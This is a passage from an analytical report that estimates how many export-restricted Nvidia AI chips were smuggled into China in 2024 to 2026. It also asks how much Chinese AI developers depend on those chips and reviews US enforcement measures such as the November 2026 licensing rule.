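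Converting dollar sales into a number of chips depends on the price, and sources disagree about how much smugglers add to it. CNAS found that smuggled chips in 2024 cost little more than chips sold legally in the United States. Epoch AI puts resale prices at up to twice what the server maker charges. A billion dollars of sales could therefore mean half as many chips if the total is in resale prices rather than the server maker's prices.

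CNAS also searched three Chinese online platforms and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single chips. Where sellers gave their stock, it averaged about 1,200 chips for those offering servers and 400 for those offering single chips. If all the sellers held that much, they had about 98,000 chips in total:

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400

CNAS treats these listings as evidence that a market exists and does not rely on the total. Some listings may be fake, and several dealers may be advertising the same stock. Large buyers probably negotiate in private and never appear in such a search. Official purchasing records show even less of the trade. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, for $1.7 million, in the seven months to January 2026.

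For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each one sells, as CNAS had done. For 2024 it uses a range of 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips:

75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips

Some buyers arrange their own imports without a vendor. Epoch AI assumes vendors handle about 82 per cent of the chips, which raises the total to about 143,000. The simulation can produce much higher totals, because one vendor who sells 12,000 chips a year sells nearly as many as eight typical vendors.

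The range also depends on how much vendors' sales rise and fall together. Epoch AI assumes that part of the variation affects the whole market and the rest affects single vendors. Treating vendors' sales as independent would make the range too narrow, because high and low sales would mostly cancel out, while assuming that every vendor sold the same random number of chips would make it implausibly wide.

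For 2025, the resale estimate uses a wider range for the number of vendors, 20 to 200, because journalists had published fewer counts. It also allows for much larger sellers, such as Gate of the Era, during the H20 ban from April to July. Its median for the two years is 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

### Combining the estimates

Epoch AI averages the diversion and resale draws, giving more weight to diversion because it includes specific quantities from indictments. Even so, the combined median of 660,000 is closer to the resale figure, because very high draws raise an average more than very low ones reduce it. For example, if the diversion draw is 200,000 and the resale draw is 1.5 million, their simple average is 850,000, which is higher than either median.

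Averaging also narrows the range, because a very high draw from one estimate is usually averaged with a more ordinary draw from the other. That is reasonable if the two estimates err independently, but they share many of their sources. If Epoch AI had instead picked one of the two estimates at random for each draw, the median would still have been between 530,000 and 700,000, but the 90 per cent range would have been about 200,000 to 2 million. This wider range seems to reflect the evidence more fairly.

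The table compares Epoch AI's results with two earlier estimates, from CNAS for 2024 and from the newsletter ChinaTalk for 2025. The 90 per cent ranges are in brackets.

| Period | Measure | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024 | H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | Chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
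| 2025 | H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |
| Both years | H100e | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59 million) |

Epoch AI's total is slightly more than the sum of its two yearly figures because these are medians, which do not simply add up. It estimates that smugglers moved about two-thirds more chips in 2025 than in 2024 but three times as much computing power, because about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells.

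CNAS usually rounds its median estimate for 2024 to 140,000 smuggled chips. In October 2023 the same researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that more than 12,500 chips would be smuggled in 2024, so their median estimate grew elevenfold once journalists began to investigate. In their model, chips reach China by two routes. Shell companies buy small quantities from resellers in third countries, and smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order large quantities directly from server makers and send some of them on to China.

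ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* takes the CNAS figure for 2024, counts each chip as one H100e and adds its own simulation for 2025. The simulation's median was 240,000 H100e before the Super Micro indictment in March 2026, which raised it by 30 per cent to 312,000.

The three estimates agree partly because they are related. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method for the resale part of its estimate. Epoch AI also thanks the researchers behind both earlier estimates for feedback. All three rely on much the same newspaper reports, so if dealers exaggerated their sales to reporters, all three are too high.

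### Two large cases, and chips that may count twice

The allegations involving Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power on Epoch AI's list, and neither has been fully proven. The table shows how much the diversion estimate depends on these two cases, given the discounts above and a detection rate of 25 per cent.

| Assumption | Known cases after discounts (H100e) | Estimated total (H100e) |
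|---|---|---|
| Both cases at their midpoints | 153,000 | 610,000 |
| Megaspeed diverted nothing | 109,000 | 430,000 |
| Only $510 million of Super Micro's servers reached China | 91,000 | 370,000 |
| Both of these lower assumptions | 47,000 | 190,000 |

The lower Super Micro assumption is probably too strict, because prosecutors also allege that most of the servers that the buyer ordered at the defendants' direction went to China.

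The Megaspeed entry has become more doubtful since April. Nvidia now says it has located "substantially" all of the missing chips (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). But two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited denied having Megaspeed's servers. If Nvidia's count is right and the detection rate stays the same, Epoch AI's diversion estimate should fall by more than a quarter.

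Five cases are on both the diversion and resale lists, but the overlap does not inflate Epoch AI's total, because Epoch AI averages the two sides rather than adding them. Those cases also amount to only about 9,000 H100e. Double counting is a bigger risk when adding up press reports. The Financial Times repeatedly named Super Micro as a maker of the servers on sale in mid-2025, when Super Micro's alleged shipments were arriving. Some of the newspaper's $1 billion could therefore be the same hardware as the $510 million in the indictment.

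Customs data provide a check that does not depend on dealers or prosecutors. According to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion of servers to China. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because exporters in Malaysia have a reason to hide the destination and importers in China have much less reason to hide the goods.

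At the value and mix of chips that Epoch AI assumes for Super Micro, $3.2 billion of servers would hold about 180,000 H100e. This one route would then account for more than a quarter of Epoch AI's central estimate. But differences in customs records can also have innocent causes, such as goods that pass through Malaysian ports without counting as Malaysian exports. The data therefore suggest that smuggling through Malaysia is large, but do not show that restricted chips account for the whole gap.

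### From "no evidence" to an admission

Nvidia denied for years that its chips were being smuggled. According to Quartz's *Restricted Nvidia AI chips worth $1 billion were reportedly smuggled into China*, Jensen Huang consistently said there was "no evidence" of AI chip diversion, and he was still saying so in May 2025. After the Financial Times report two months later, Nvidia argued that building data centres from smuggled products made no technical or financial sense, partly because it does not support them. The lack of support makes smuggled chips less useful, and ChinaTalk considers it unclear how easily other engineers can repair them, but buyers evidently still thought them worth tens of thousands of dollars each.

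On 3 December 2026 Huang changed his position before the Senate Banking Committee. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he told the committee's chairman he did believe smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (WKYU, 2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling.

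Huang still says that Nvidia has complied with export controls and never knowingly diverted chips. He placed the smuggling far down the supply chain, among "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). That fits most of the court cases, in which the false buyer dealt with a server maker or distributor.

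His account of Megaspeed is harder to reconcile with the earlier denials. Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of the US investigation into the company, months before he said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. He also said Nvidia's general counsel had put Megaspeed on Nvidia's no-sale list because inspections of some shipments had been blocked. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but is still investigating. Huang does not believe it did, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026).

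Nvidia could honestly have said in 2025 that it had no proof of smuggling, since an investigation and a blocked inspection are not proof. Instead it said there was no evidence, although by then several newspapers had interviewed dealers and Singapore had charged three men with fraud over servers.

### Estimates that reach into 2026

The CNAS estimate covers only 2024, and the Epoch AI and ChinaTalk estimates stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI did not forecast 2026 because the incentives conflicted. Licensed H200 sales and the break-up of several large smuggling schemes should have reduced smuggling, but China let in few of the licensed chips, so buyers still had a reason to buy smuggled ones.

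Two later figures suggest a much larger trade. Grunewald cites a report in The Information that Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion through Chinese companies that moved about 240,000 restricted chips into China. That is more chips than in all the cases on Epoch AI's list combined. The claim comes from two people who know her, and it is unclear how much these shipments overlap with Megaspeed's own purchases.

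In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China, not counting compliant models such as the H20. SemiAnalysis did not give a number of chips, but Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* calculates that 1.5 gigawatts is equivalent to 1.5 million B200s, at 1,000 watts each, or 2.1 million H200s, at 700 watts each.

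These conversions assume that SemiAnalysis counted only the power used by the accelerators. If it counted the whole data centre, including cooling and networking, the number is lower. Grunewald estimates that the $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers would need more than 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts about 80,000 chips in them. That is at least 1,250 watts per chip. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million chips. If the mix of chips were the same as in the Super Micro case, they would equal about 2.1 million H100e.

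Even this lower reading is well above the top of Epoch AI's range, but it also covers about ten more months. If Epoch AI's median for the end of 2025 is right, smugglers would have had to bring in about 1.4 million H100e in roughly the first ten months of 2026 to reach this figure, three times as much as in all of 2025. SemiAnalysis probably also believes that more chips were smuggled before 2026 than Epoch AI estimates. Without SemiAnalysis's chip counts and sources, outsiders cannot check which estimate is closer.

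## How much Chinese AI depends on smuggled chips

Smuggled chips probably made up about a third of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. Losing them would not necessarily eliminate a third of Chinese AI, because training the leading models takes a small part of the total and companies could replace some of the rest. Dependence on smuggled chips can mean their share of all computing power, their share of frontier training, or what Chinese companies would lose if no more arrived.

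### Share of China's computing power

According to Epoch AI, the nearly 300,000 H100e in publicly alleged smuggling cases equal about a quarter of what China had legally imported or made by the end of 2025. Legal imports and domestic production therefore came to about 1.2 million H100e, and the smuggled share is:

smuggled ÷ (smuggled + 1.2 million)

| Epoch AI's estimate | Smuggled (H100e) | Total in China (H100e) | Smuggled share |
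|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.49 million | 19% |
| Middle | 660,000 | 1.86 million | 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

ChinaTalk estimated a lower share. It counted 460,000 H100e of legal imports, 904,000 of Chinese-made chips and 452,000 of smuggled chips, so smuggled chips supplied 25 per cent of the computing power in the country. ChinaTalk also estimated that Chinese companies rented about 1.03 million H100e abroad. If that counts as Chinese computing power, the smuggled share falls to 16 per cent.

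These shares are based on rated peak performance, which overstates what Huawei's chips deliver. DeepSeek's tests suggest that an Ascend 910C achieves about three-quarters of its rated performance. With Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling, applying that discount to all the Chinese-made chips in ChinaTalk's count raises the smuggled share only from 33 to 37 per cent. Uncertainty about the number of smuggled chips affects the share far more.

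Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor". In Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, a spokesperson put diversion at less than half of one per cent "in recent court cases" and said it was tiny compared with China's domestic computing power. The percentage appears to be a share of Nvidia's worldwide sales, and it covers only cases that reached court. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts China's legal holdings at just over 5 per cent of the world total, so even a small share of Nvidia's output makes a large difference in China.

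The smuggled share at the end of 2026 is more speculative. Huawei's estimated output for the year and roughly 80,000 licensed Nvidia chips would bring the legal and domestic total to about 2.2 million H100e, before counting other Chinese designers. If smuggling only matched its 2025 pace, smuggled chips would still make up about 35 per cent. If smugglers had brought in 2.1 million H100e in all, which is one reading of SemiAnalysis's estimate, the share would be nearly half.

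### Which chips trained the leading models

DeepSeek did not need smuggled chips for V3, the model it released in December 2024. It reported using Nvidia H800s, which Chinese companies could legally import until October 2023. The training took 2,788,000 chip-hours, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. That is about 57 days on the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek disclosed. DeepSeek would have had a reason to hide any restricted H100s, but V3's design supports the company's account because it suits the H800's slow links between chips.

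The evidence suggests that later models used restricted chips. DeepSeek failed to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and in late 2025 The Information alleged that DeepSeek was using 2,000 to 2,300 smuggled Nvidia Blackwells. Buyers had supposedly installed them in data centres in Southeast Asia, then taken them apart and shipped them to China. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek denied this and said it was using H800s and Ascend 910Cs. Nvidia called the story "far-fetched".

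In February 2026 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the US government got this information, according to Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. DeepSeek did not respond, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the circumstances.

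Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* followed in November with technical evidence. Before training starts, software fills a model with random numbers, and their arrangement depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Training changes these numbers but leaves traces of them in the finished model. If a model was available for download, the researchers could search for the combination of chip and random seed that reproduces the traces.

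The search covered about 6 trillion combinations. The strongest match expected by chance in a search that large is about 8 standard deviations, but the strongest matches for six Chinese models ranged from 49 to 1,385. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

| Developer | Newest models tested | Chip generation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash, V4-Pro | Blackwell |
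| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1-Pro | Blackwell |
| MiniMax | M3 | Blackwell |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | Blackwell |
| Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi, StepFun | Newest readable model from each | Hopper |
| Meituan | LongCat-2.0 | No Nvidia pattern found |

Detecting Hopper chips does not imply smuggling. The method cannot distinguish an H800 from an H100 or H200, and China legally imported about 116,000 H800s, enough for more than fifty clusters the size of the one used to train DeepSeek-V3. Detecting Blackwell chips would be stronger evidence of smuggling, because no one has reported a US licence to export them to China.

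The match shows which chip a developer used to create the model's starting values. The developer could then have trained the model on a different chip, but would have had little reason to switch. Specially configured AMD chips could leave the same pattern, but the researchers ruled them out for V4-Flash and thought them very unlikely for the other models. China cannot freely import those AMD chips either.

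The larger gap in the evidence is where the chips were. A company that trained on Blackwells in Malaysia or Thailand may have rented them, and most companies then thought such rentals were lawful. If the US official is right that DeepSeek's chips were in Inner Mongolia, they were smuggled. Accounts of the chips used for Moonshot's Kimi K3 differ. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had used GB300 systems in Thailand. The Information reported that Moonshot had combined Blackwells from at least two Chinese cloud providers because neither had enough, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*. Both accounts could be true, since Chinese cloud providers also operate abroad.

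Documents seen by Bloomberg indicate that some restricted chips are in China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes an August 2026 contract for Moonshot to rent 32 servers in the western city of Qingyang. The servers' owner, a Beijing company that calls itself a drone distributor, had bought them from a firm that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the owner. At eight chips per server, the contract covers 256 B300s, about a tenth of the number Unemployment Labs thinks Kimi K3 needed.

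Training clusters are small compared with the total number of smuggled chips. Unemployment Labs estimates that five of the six models took between 500 and 3,000 Blackwells each, for two to three months in most cases. (The sixth, K3.1-Pro, may be a further-trained version of K3.) Together that is 6,600 to 9,250 chips, or 16,500 to 23,000 H100e at 2.5 H100e per chip. This is about 3 per cent of Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling. Even the top of the researchers' ranges would be only about 10 per cent.

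However, developers also need computing to test designs and train smaller versions, and the final run may account for a fifth or less of a model's total computing, according to Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. Still, a modest number of smuggled chips could supply all the computing that several leading companies need for training, so stopping most of the smuggling might not affect their training at all.

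### Models trained on Chinese chips

Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to data from Chinese technology companies cited in Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). The Unemployment Labs results give a rough update, in which nine of ten developers trained their newest readable model on Nvidia chips. The proportion is almost the same, but the results leave out companies that do not publish their models, and the one model trained without Nvidia chips is much larger than earlier attempts to do this.

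Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion for each token. The usual estimate of training work is six operations per active parameter per token, and Meituan used about 35 trillion tokens:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations

Meituan did not name the chip, but said that each one had less memory than an H800's 80 gigabytes, which rules out the Ascend 910C and 950. Cunningham thinks it was probably the older 910B or something similar. If so, it may not have been entirely domestic, because Huawei has used TSMC dies and Korean memory in its Ascend 910 chips. Cunningham also estimates that the final run took about 33 days.

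Meituan says LongCat's training run finished without reverting to an earlier saved version. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible, but Meituan has not published the run's duration, failure rate or efficiency. Third-party tests place LongCat level with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the leading models. Chinese chips can therefore handle a very large training run, but nobody has yet shown that they can train a leading model.

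DeepSeek's V4 is sometimes described as a second example. DeepSeek optimised it for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that Ascends had done some of the training. But training includes both pre-training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, and post-training, in which developers refine it. In much of post-training, the model writes many answers, which are then scored, so the chip's workload is similar to that of ordinary use. Huawei did not specify which stage used its chips. Together with the Blackwell traces, this suggests that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Nvidia hardware and used Ascends for some of the later work.

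### The chips that run the models

Chinese companies depend less on smuggled chips to serve their users. DeepSeek's own service runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware. In a leaked transcript, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors that DeepSeek had about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he considered equal to about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells. Cunningham estimates that these could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day if most of the work went to the smaller V4-Flash, or 3 to 5 trillion with V4-Pro. He estimates demand from DeepSeek's paying customers at 3 to 10 trillion.

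Moonshot relies heavily on H20s to run Kimi K3, and China imported about 1.5 million of them legally. Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is generating answers. Each H20 has 4 terabytes per second, so together they have 6 million terabytes per second. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers brought in 466,000 chips by the end of 2025. Even if all of those were Blackwells, with 8 terabytes per second each, their combined bandwidth would be only 3.7 million.

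There are still too few chips for serving users. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers within 48 hours of launching K3 because demand had nearly reached its capacity, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) reports that Chinese users consumed about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, almost four times as many as six months earlier. It describes research and serving customers as competing for the same chips. A smuggled chip used only for training can therefore help serve customers by freeing another chip for that work.

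### Universities and institutes with military ties

The US controls are meant mainly to hinder military uses of AI, and a military project may need far fewer chips than a chatbot. Purchases by institutes with defence ties could therefore matter even if they add almost nothing to the national total. C4ADS found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, in Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. That is about 0.01 per cent of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought in.

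C4ADS gives four examples. A state-owned institute under China's industry ministry bought four A100s for a communications platform. Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s and ten gaming cards to control a container terminal remotely. The university has supplied a design institute belonging to a state shipbuilder that does defence work. Peking University's health science centre bought networking equipment for medical AI, and Minzu University bought a facial recognition server for a "smart classroom".

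None of these examples is a documented military use. Only the A100 purchase is a completed order for a named, restricted accelerator. The Shanghai contract had not been awarded, the Peking University order was for networking equipment, and C4ADS does not name the chip in the Minzu server. The links to the defence industry are also often indirect. C4ADS may be right that a civilian purpose can conceal a military one, but these contracts are not enough to show how often that happens.

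The sample could also be missing most of the trade. It includes only chips that buyers named in public records, and armed forces have little reason to publish their most sensitive purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* reports that an earlier C4ADS investigation covering several years found $6.48 million of such purchases, and that the US government provides most of C4ADS's funding. The records show that restricted chips reach state institutes in small lots, but they can't be used to estimate how many the Chinese military has or what it could do without them.

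### What China would lose if smuggling stopped

If smuggling stopped, the smuggled chips already in China would keep working, though Nvidia does not service them, but China's computing power would grow more slowly. Smugglers delivered the equivalent of about 480,000 H100 chips in 2025. The same amount in 2026 would be roughly a third of the new computing power from smuggling, Huawei and licensed imports combined. Chinese companies could replace more of it for some workloads than for others.

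For training, the closest substitute for smuggled chips is renting chips abroad, because they are the same Nvidia chips and run the same software. A Wall Street Journal report cited by Unemployment Labs describes about 36,000 Blackwells being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, around four times as many as the five training clusters above needed in total. A user in Beijing can start a training run in Malaysia and collect the result later, because training is sensitive mainly to delays between chips in the same cluster. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, citing long-distance delays, but the bigger problem is that much of the rented capacity is spread over many sites.

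As long as Chinese companies can rent Blackwells, ending smuggling would probably do little to stop them from training leading models. Losing both smuggled and rented chips would hurt them much more, because they would then have to train mainly on Huawei's chips or on the Nvidia chips already in China. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, about six months apart. If each model took twice as long to develop, the gap would grow to about a year. That would be a serious delay in such a fast-moving field, but Moonshot could still release models.

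Huawei's chips are a better substitute for Nvidia's in inference than in training. Cunningham estimates that a GB300 does the inference work of about three Ascend 950DTs but the training work of eight to ten. He calculates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete a final training run the size of Kimi K3's in about 49 days, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on efficiency and breakdowns. The same number of GB300s could in theory do it in about five days. To run all the experiments as well, a developer would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s for much of a year.

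Epoch AI's forecast of 320,000 950DTs for 2026 is probably too high, and even that many would be enough for only a few such programmes. But large groups of Ascends already exist. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia whose 910Bs and 910Cs are equivalent to an estimated 81,000 H100s. That is several times the combined peak arithmetic performance of the five Blackwell clusters. The difficulty is getting so many weaker chips to work together for months.

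More efficient methods have reduced the number of chips needed for training. LongCat uses only some of its parameters for each token, and training it would have taken 33 times as much computation if it had used them all. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time. Efficient design helps a company with few chips build a strong model, but American companies can use the same techniques on far more hardware. CSIS points out that companies usually use such savings to build more capable models. Moonshot is already planning a much larger successor to K3 and looking for more Blackwell chips to train it.

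The largest potential substitute for smuggled chips is another Nvidia chip, the H200. The H200s and AMD MI325Xs that the United States had approved for sale to China by May 2026 have more total computing power than Epoch AI's middle estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025. Few had arrived by the autumn, partly because of Beijing's own restrictions. China's government has therefore made its companies more dependent on smuggled chips than US policy alone would have.

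### Does smuggling show that Chinese chips are inadequate?

Supporters of strict controls often cite the smuggling as evidence that China's chips are not good enough. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* reports that some China experts believe Beijing would not need to smuggle chips on a large scale if it had comparable technology. Leland Miller, a member of a congressional commission on China, said the Super Micro case reflected "enormous desperation" for advanced chips. Saif Khan, a former White House official, argued that DeepSeek's alleged use of Blackwells showed a massive shortfall in China's domestic production.

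The argument runs as follows:

1. Chinese companies go to great trouble and expense to get smuggled chips.
2. They would not do this if they could get Chinese chips that did the same job.
3. Chinese chips are therefore inadequate.

There is good evidence that smuggled chips are expensive to use, at least recently. The disputed Moonshot contract put the rent at about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg estimates is 4.5 times the American rate. The legal trouble for companies that use the chips is easier to exaggerate than the expense, because smugglers outside China take most of the risk.

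It is less certain that buyers would stop buying smuggled chips if they had comparable Chinese ones, because they could have other reasons to prefer Nvidia. A lower price was apparently not one of them. The $1 billion of chips reportedly smuggled in three months of 2025 cost about $23,000 per H100e, while an Ascend 910C cost about 90,000 yuan before this year's price rises, or roughly $17,000 per H100e. The Ascend's poorer performance in use would remove most of that difference.

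A stronger explanation for the smuggling is habit, since engineers who have spent years writing CUDA programs may prefer Nvidia even when another chip would do. CNAS lists mature software among the reasons for smuggling, along with performance and availability. But habit does not explain why DeepSeek still appears to have pre-trained V4 on Nvidia's Blackwells, after adapting its models to run on Huawei's Ascends and getting help from Huawei's engineers with R2. Poor software for the Ascends would explain this better than unfamiliarity, and poor software is part of what makes a chip inadequate for a buyer.

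Companies might also smuggle chips because there are too few good Chinese ones to meet demand. In July 2026 customers were waiting up to six months for large servers with Chinese chips. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) expects domestic products to take nearly 90 per cent of China's high-end market this year, so buyers seem willing to use them. If Huawei's chips matched Nvidia's but its factories could make only a million a year, some companies would still look for smuggled chips. Khan's version of the argument, which is about the shortfall in production, is therefore sounder than the claim that China lacks comparable technology.

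The best evidence for the second premise comes from 2023. While Nvidia could legally sell the A800 and H800 to China, there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling, according to reporting by The Information that CSIS cites. Smuggling grew after the United States restricted those chips. Buyers evidently lose interest in smuggled chips when they can legally get chips that are nearly as good. But the legal chips were also Nvidia products that ran CUDA and came in large numbers, so we can't tell from this episode how much performance, software and supply each mattered.

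Smuggling is thus good evidence that Chinese companies could not get enough chips that served them as well as Nvidia's, but poor evidence about any particular Chinese chip. Speed tests and production figures are more direct evidence on both points. Most of the known smuggling also happened before Huawei's 950DT existed. Once that chip is widely available, grey-market prices could help show how buyers rate it. If smuggling falls because enforcement has improved, the price of a smuggled Blackwell should rise, but if it falls because buyers are satisfied with the 950DT, the price should drop.

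## Enforcement along the route, and whether tighter controls widen the gap

There are several chances to stop a restricted chip on its way to China. The seller vets the customer, the government may require a licence, inspectors can visit after delivery, and prosecutors can bring charges if those checks fail. The United States is now adding a check on the chip's location. Smugglers have got past the older checks, often by supplying the papers and hardware that the checkers relied on.

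### What sellers know about their customers

Sellers' own checks on buyers cost the government the least. They work against buyers with weak cover stories. A California company's questions, for example, ended a $170 million order placed in the name of a Thai firm. But the checks failed when Hsu falsely named an American end user to Lenovo, and in the alleged Super Micro scheme, two of the people accused of evading them worked for the seller. Sellers also lose revenue when they refuse an order, and the law punishes them only if they knew or had strong reason to suspect where the chips were going.

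A rule that BIS issued in November 2026 makes it riskier for exporters not to ask foreign data centres how they check their customers. If a data centre cannot or will not explain, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of any forbidden use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Sellers also need the names of companies to avoid, which BIS publishes on the Entity List. BIS added 82 organisations in March 2025, 32 in September and 29 in October, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update* (2026). It then added none until it listed Megaspeed and its associates on 23 November 2026, more than 13 months later. From 2018 to 2024, BIS had made additions every 35 days on average (Koren and Spicher, *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, 2026). At that pace, it would have made about a dozen rounds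 during the gap.

A list of restricted companies becomes less effective if it isn't updated, because smugglers can change names. Koren and Spicher give the example of Tenco, which BIS listed in 2019 for trying to buy American electronics for Iranian weapons. By 2024 it had changed its name twice. In September 2025 BIS tried to address such evasion by extending the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, an estimated 20,000 companies in China alone. After Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in October, BIS suspended that rule for a year and paused other export control actions affecting China.

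CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* quotes a former Commerce official who calls the halt in listings "just a complete stop". Former staff also accuse Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, of making every minor decision himself. They spoke anonymously and may have grievances, but the official record confirms the gap in listings. BIS said in June that it used the list and its other tools every day, according to Malay Mail (2026). It has also become stricter with companies already on the list. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that BIS granted 16 new licences involving them in the last three quarters of 2025, while the previous administration had granted more than 2,100. Stricter licensing does not stop front companies that are too new to be on the list.

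### Licences and the November 2026 rule

When a licence is required, an official looks at the order before the chips leave. For most of the time smugglers were using Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, exporters needed no licence to ship there. A new rule has required one since 19 November 2026.

| Destination | When an exporter needs a licence | How BIS decides |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Always, unless the user or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States | Case by case |
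| United Arab Emirates | Unless only preapproved organisations take part | Presumption of approval |
| Data centres anywhere that provide remote computing to Chinese companies | If they provide more than 12 million TPP | Case by case |

BIS chose the five countries because it sees an unacceptable risk of diversion there, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Smugglers can also route chips through countries outside the five. The New Jersey network sent its chips towards Canada, and the suspects in Taiwan planned to use Japan.

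To use the exception for American companies, an exporter must file a monthly report naming the parties, the product, its TPP and the quantity, according to The National Law Review (2026). Some front companies have been American, including Janford Realtor, which had an address in Tampa and nominally could have claimed the exception. The report would at least have left a record of an estate agency acquiring A100s for use in Malaysia.

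The limit on remote computing is easier to picture in chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,800, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The same limit allows about 222 B300s, or roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks. Training DeepSeek-V3 on 760 H100s would take about five months. If training Kimi K3 took two to three months on 2,500 Blackwells, it would take two years or more on 222. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips at one site for experiments and modest models, but not enough to train a leading model in a useful time. One report describes 36,000 Blackwells being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, about 120 times the limit.

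Splitting a rental between data centres does not avoid the limit if the sites share work, because BIS counts them together. It also counts computing power that a non-Chinese customer uses to train models for a Chinese company. The main exception is for systems that only rank or recommend content and products. If the supplier files the paperwork, ByteDance could keep renting any number of chips to choose videos for its users, but not to run a chatbot.

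Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one risk losing access to future exports. The licence requirement could matter more to China than an end to smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies were renting more than twice as much computing power abroad as smugglers had brought in. The effect depends on how many licences BIS grants and whether data centres tell the truth about their customers. Companies that lose their rented chips will also have more reason to buy smuggled ones.

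The rule also covers chip factories, which now need a licence to deliver certain advanced chips anywhere in the world unless BIS has approved the designer or the designer qualifies as authorised. That should make it harder to get dies through other companies' orders, as Huawei did from TSMC.

### Malaysia's own permit

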